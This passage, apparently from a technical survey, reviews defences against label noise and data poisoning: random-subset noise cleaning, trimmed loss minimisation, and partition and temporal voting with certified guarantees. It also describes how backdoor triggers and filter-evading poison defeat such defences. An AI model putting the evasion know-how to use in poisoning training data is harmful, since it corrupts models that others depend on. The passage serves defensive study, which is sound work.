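The algorithm that tolerates malicious noise in this proof gets information about the attack from inputs that appear with both labels, because the attacker must have produced at least one of the two samples. For algorithms that ignore such pairs, choosing the samples helps the attacker by a factor of at most about two.

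### Separating random errors with random subsets

A learner can satisfy the PAC standard without identifying which samples are corrupt. Liu, Jin and Han (2026) prove in *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* that a defender can identify them under certain assumptions.

The defender draws many random subsets of the data, with each sample entering each subset with probability q. For every sample, consider the share of wrong labels in the subsets that contain it, averaged over those subsets. A mislabelled sample always adds itself to the count, so its average is higher than a clean sample's by about

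(1 − q) / [(N − 1)q + 1]

where N is the size of the dataset. With 1,000 samples and q = 0.4, a subset has about 400 samples and the difference is 0.15 percentage points. Averaging over enough subsets makes even this small difference visible. In a simulation with 800 clean samples, 200 noisy ones and two million subsets, the averages formed two separate peaks.

The defender can't observe the share of wrong labels in a subset, so Liu and colleagues replace it with the cross-validation error. They train a classifier on part of the subset, test it on the rest and repeat this with different parts. They prove that the average error is approximately a linear function of the average share of wrong labels, so the defender can divide the samples by their errors. This division is unreliable with limited data, so the method removes only the worse half of the suspected samples at a time. It stops when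 the cross-validation error of the samples it would keep no longer falls.

On eight small two-class tasks with 40% of labels flipped at random, the method, using a support vector machine with a curved boundary, left 11.3% wrong labels and kept 78% of the clean samples. An older method based on support vectors left 16.3% wrong labels and kept 71% of the clean samples. With 10% of labels flipped, the new method left 0.5% wrong labels. On human labels from CIFAR-10H, it lowered the error rate from 4.6% to below 0.9%.

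The argument about shares depends only on the defender's random draws. An attacker can't control which subsets a sample enters, so the argument also holds for poisoned samples. Whether the corruption is random matters when the defender uses the classifier's error in place of the share. For this step, Liu and colleagues assume that all samples are independent draws, that clean and noisy samples have the same distribution of inputs, and that the error rises with the share of wrong labels.

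A backdoor can break the last two assumptions. If a subset contains many stickered trucks labelled "deer", a classifier trained on some of them may predict "deer" for the others, and the cross-validation counts these predictions as correct. The sticker is easier to recognise than an ordinary truck, so adding more stickered trucks could lower the error, and the method would then rank them as cleaner than clean samples. Liu and colleagues tested only random flips and human errors.

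### Trimmed loss, one rule for noise and backdoors

Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, tried to handle accidental errors and backdoors with the same rule. The trimmed loss is the smallest total loss that any model can reach on any αn of the n samples, where α is the share to keep. Finding the best subset and the best model together is intractable in general, so they alternate between the two:

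1. Train a model on all the samples.
2. Keep the αn samples with the lowest loss.
3. Retrain on those samples, then return to step 2 with the new model.

For example, if five measurements of a quantity are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 6.0, and the model is a single number fitted by squared error, the first fit is the mean, 2.0. Keeping the four measurements closest to 2.0 drops the 6.0. The next fit is 1.0, and further rounds don't change it.

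The guarantee for arbitrary corruption covers linear models. Each round at least halves the distance between the fitted and true parameters, apart from an error that depends on the random scatter in the clean data. This error may remain even with unlimited data. An attacker can choose the wrong outputs freely, but the inputs must be intact and well spread in every direction. The share of clean samples must also exceed a fixed threshold, and α must be smaller than the share of clean samples.

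Shen and Sanghavi then applied the method to deep networks, where the theorem doesn't hold. They set α five percentage points below the true share of clean samples, which required knowing roughly what that share was. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of each class relabeled as one other class, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 81.0%, compared with 90.1% for training on the clean samples alone. With half the labels wrong at random, it rose from 64.7% to 82.5%.

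For the backdoor tests, they added triggered pictures from another class, equal to 5% of the target class (about 250 in CIFAR-10), and dropped the 2% of samples with the highest loss. Attack success fell from between 96% and 98% to at most 1.3%. The method performed poorly unless they stopped training early in each of the first four rounds.

This seems to contradict Anti-Backdoor Learning, which found that poisoned samples have the *lowest* loss early in training. The amount of poison probably explains much of the difference. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the dataset, whereas 250 pictures are only 0.5% of it, too few for the network to learn the trigger so quickly. Trimming the samples with the highest loss may therefore work against a small amount of poison but fail against a large one, and an attacker can choose the amount.

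### Attacks that pass the filter

Data sanitisation means removing suspicious samples before the final training, usually by filtering outliers, such as samples far from their class average or with a high loss. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) shows that attackers can get past such filters and still damage the model. An attacker who knows the filter can search for the most harmful samples that it accepts. The damage these samples can do depends on how tightly the filter restricts the attacker's choice. In Dey and Islam's tests, label flips chosen to pass a check produced a much weaker backdoor.

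Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make a more general objection in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on these pictures tended to classify other animals and objects as cats when they had a hat. But a dataset nobody had tampered with could also happen to contain many cats in hats. If the two datasets were identical, any detector that uses only the data would have to give the same answer for both.

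Some triggers need no attacker at all. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10 classifiers. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every backdoor defence has to assume something about the data or the attack. They describe four kinds of assumption and how each can fail:

- Poisoned samples form a separate group in the network's features. An adaptive attacker can design them to mix with the clean ones.
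- The trigger has a certain form, such as a small size. The hat is an example of one that may not.
- Training on poisoned samples doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones. Some clean-label attacks violate this.
- The features needed for good accuracy each occur in more samples than the attacker can poison. Real datasets also depend on rare features.

### A stated assumption that makes detection possible

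Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as how much adding one more sample with the feature to the training set changes the model's output on such samples. If a natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better backdoor, so they see no reason for a defence to single out the trigger.

One method measures a feature's strength by training many networks on random subsets of the data and estimating how much each training sample affects the output on every other sample. It then searches for the group of samples that most strongly support one another's labels. This group is provably the exact set of poisoned samples if the estimates are accurate enough and the trigger is stronger, by a sufficient margin, than every other feature that appears in equally many samples.

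An exact search is impractical, so the method uses an approximate one that scores each sample. In eight tests on CIFAR-10, four with changed labels and four with correct ones, accuracy on triggered pictures was between 11% and 76% without a defence. Removing the samples with the highest scores, usually 10% of the dataset, raised this to between 83% and 85%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. The estimates for each test required training 100,000 networks.

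The assumption failed in one test with 5% poison. Each subset contained half the training set, which included enough poison for the network to learn the trigger fully, so adding another poisoned sample made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. The strength estimates had an AUROC of 0.61, which rose to 0.99 when the subsets contained 30% of the data. However, Khaddaj and colleagues found the problem by using the true list of poisoned samples, which a defender wouldn't have.

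The proof also identifies only one feature, while Alex and colleagues planted seven backdoors in the same dataset. A different assumption can work as well in practice. Inverse Self-Paced Learning, a defence that assumes poisoned samples don't help with clean ones, gave higher accuracy on triggered pictures in six of the eight tests. In the other two, both clean-label attacks, its accuracy was 2 and 13 points lower.

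### Voting without a split

A defender can also limit the influence of each sample without deciding which ones are poisoned. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the data into k parts, train a separate model on each, and let the models vote. As *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes it, a deterministic hash function assigns each sample to a part. The class with the most votes wins, and ties go to the class listed first.

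Suppose 250 models vote on a picture, with 120 votes for "truck", 80 for "automobile" and 50 for other classes. An inserted sample enters only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If that vote moves from "truck" to "automobile", the lead shrinks by two. After 19 insertions, "truck" still wins by at least 101 to 99. After 20, the vote could be 100 to 100, and "automobile" would win the tie if it comes first in the list of classes. So 19 insertions cannot change the prediction, whatever their pictures and labels.

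Altering an existing sample counts as one deletion and one insertion, because the altered version may be assigned to a different part. The same vote is therefore guaranteed to hold against only nine altered samples. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger doesn't already cause errors in models trained on clean data.

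Levine and Feizi could guarantee the predictions for at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions on MNIST, but against only nine (0.018% of the training set) on CIFAR-10. For attacks that change only labels, they let every model train on all the images but gave it only the labels in its own part of the data. This gives each model more to learn from, but an altered image would reach every model.

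The main drawback is lower accuracy. With 250 parts, each model trains on only 200 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures, about 20 per class. If the dataset has 40 pictures of trucks taken from an odd angle, at most 40 of the 250 models have trained on one, and the rest can outvote them. Khaddaj and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as significant. Using fewer parts makes each model better but weakens the guarantee, because the lead can't exceed the number of models. In tests by Souly and colleagues, attacks with 250 poisoned documents worked. To guarantee a prediction against that many insertions, a defender would need more than 500 models, each trained on less than 0.2% of the data.

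*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each sample to train several models, in a planned pattern. The lethal dose conjecture is, roughly, that if a learner needs at least n clean samples to classify an input correctly, a dataset of N samples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If it is true, there is little room for further improvement, because both voting methods already come within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee when they use the most data-efficient learner.

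In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) object that an attacker can often add more samples easily, so it isn't safe to assume a fixed limit on how many are poisoned. They divide the data by date instead. In the simplest version, each month's data is used to train one model, and the latest k models vote. Suppose 24 monthly models classify a news headline and an attack began three months ago. The attack can affect only the last three models. If the other 21 vote 13 to 8, their lead of five is larger than the three votes in doubt, so the attacker can't change the prediction, however many headlines they have published.

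This protection is weaker against a patient attacker. After twelve months, half of the 24 models could be poisoned, and the other half could at best tie the vote, even if they all agreed. The method also makes the classifier slow to learn anything new, because when a category first appears, most of the voting models have not been trained on it. Wang and Feizi tested the method on headlines from 2012 to 2017, and most of the 41 news categories appeared in only some of the months.
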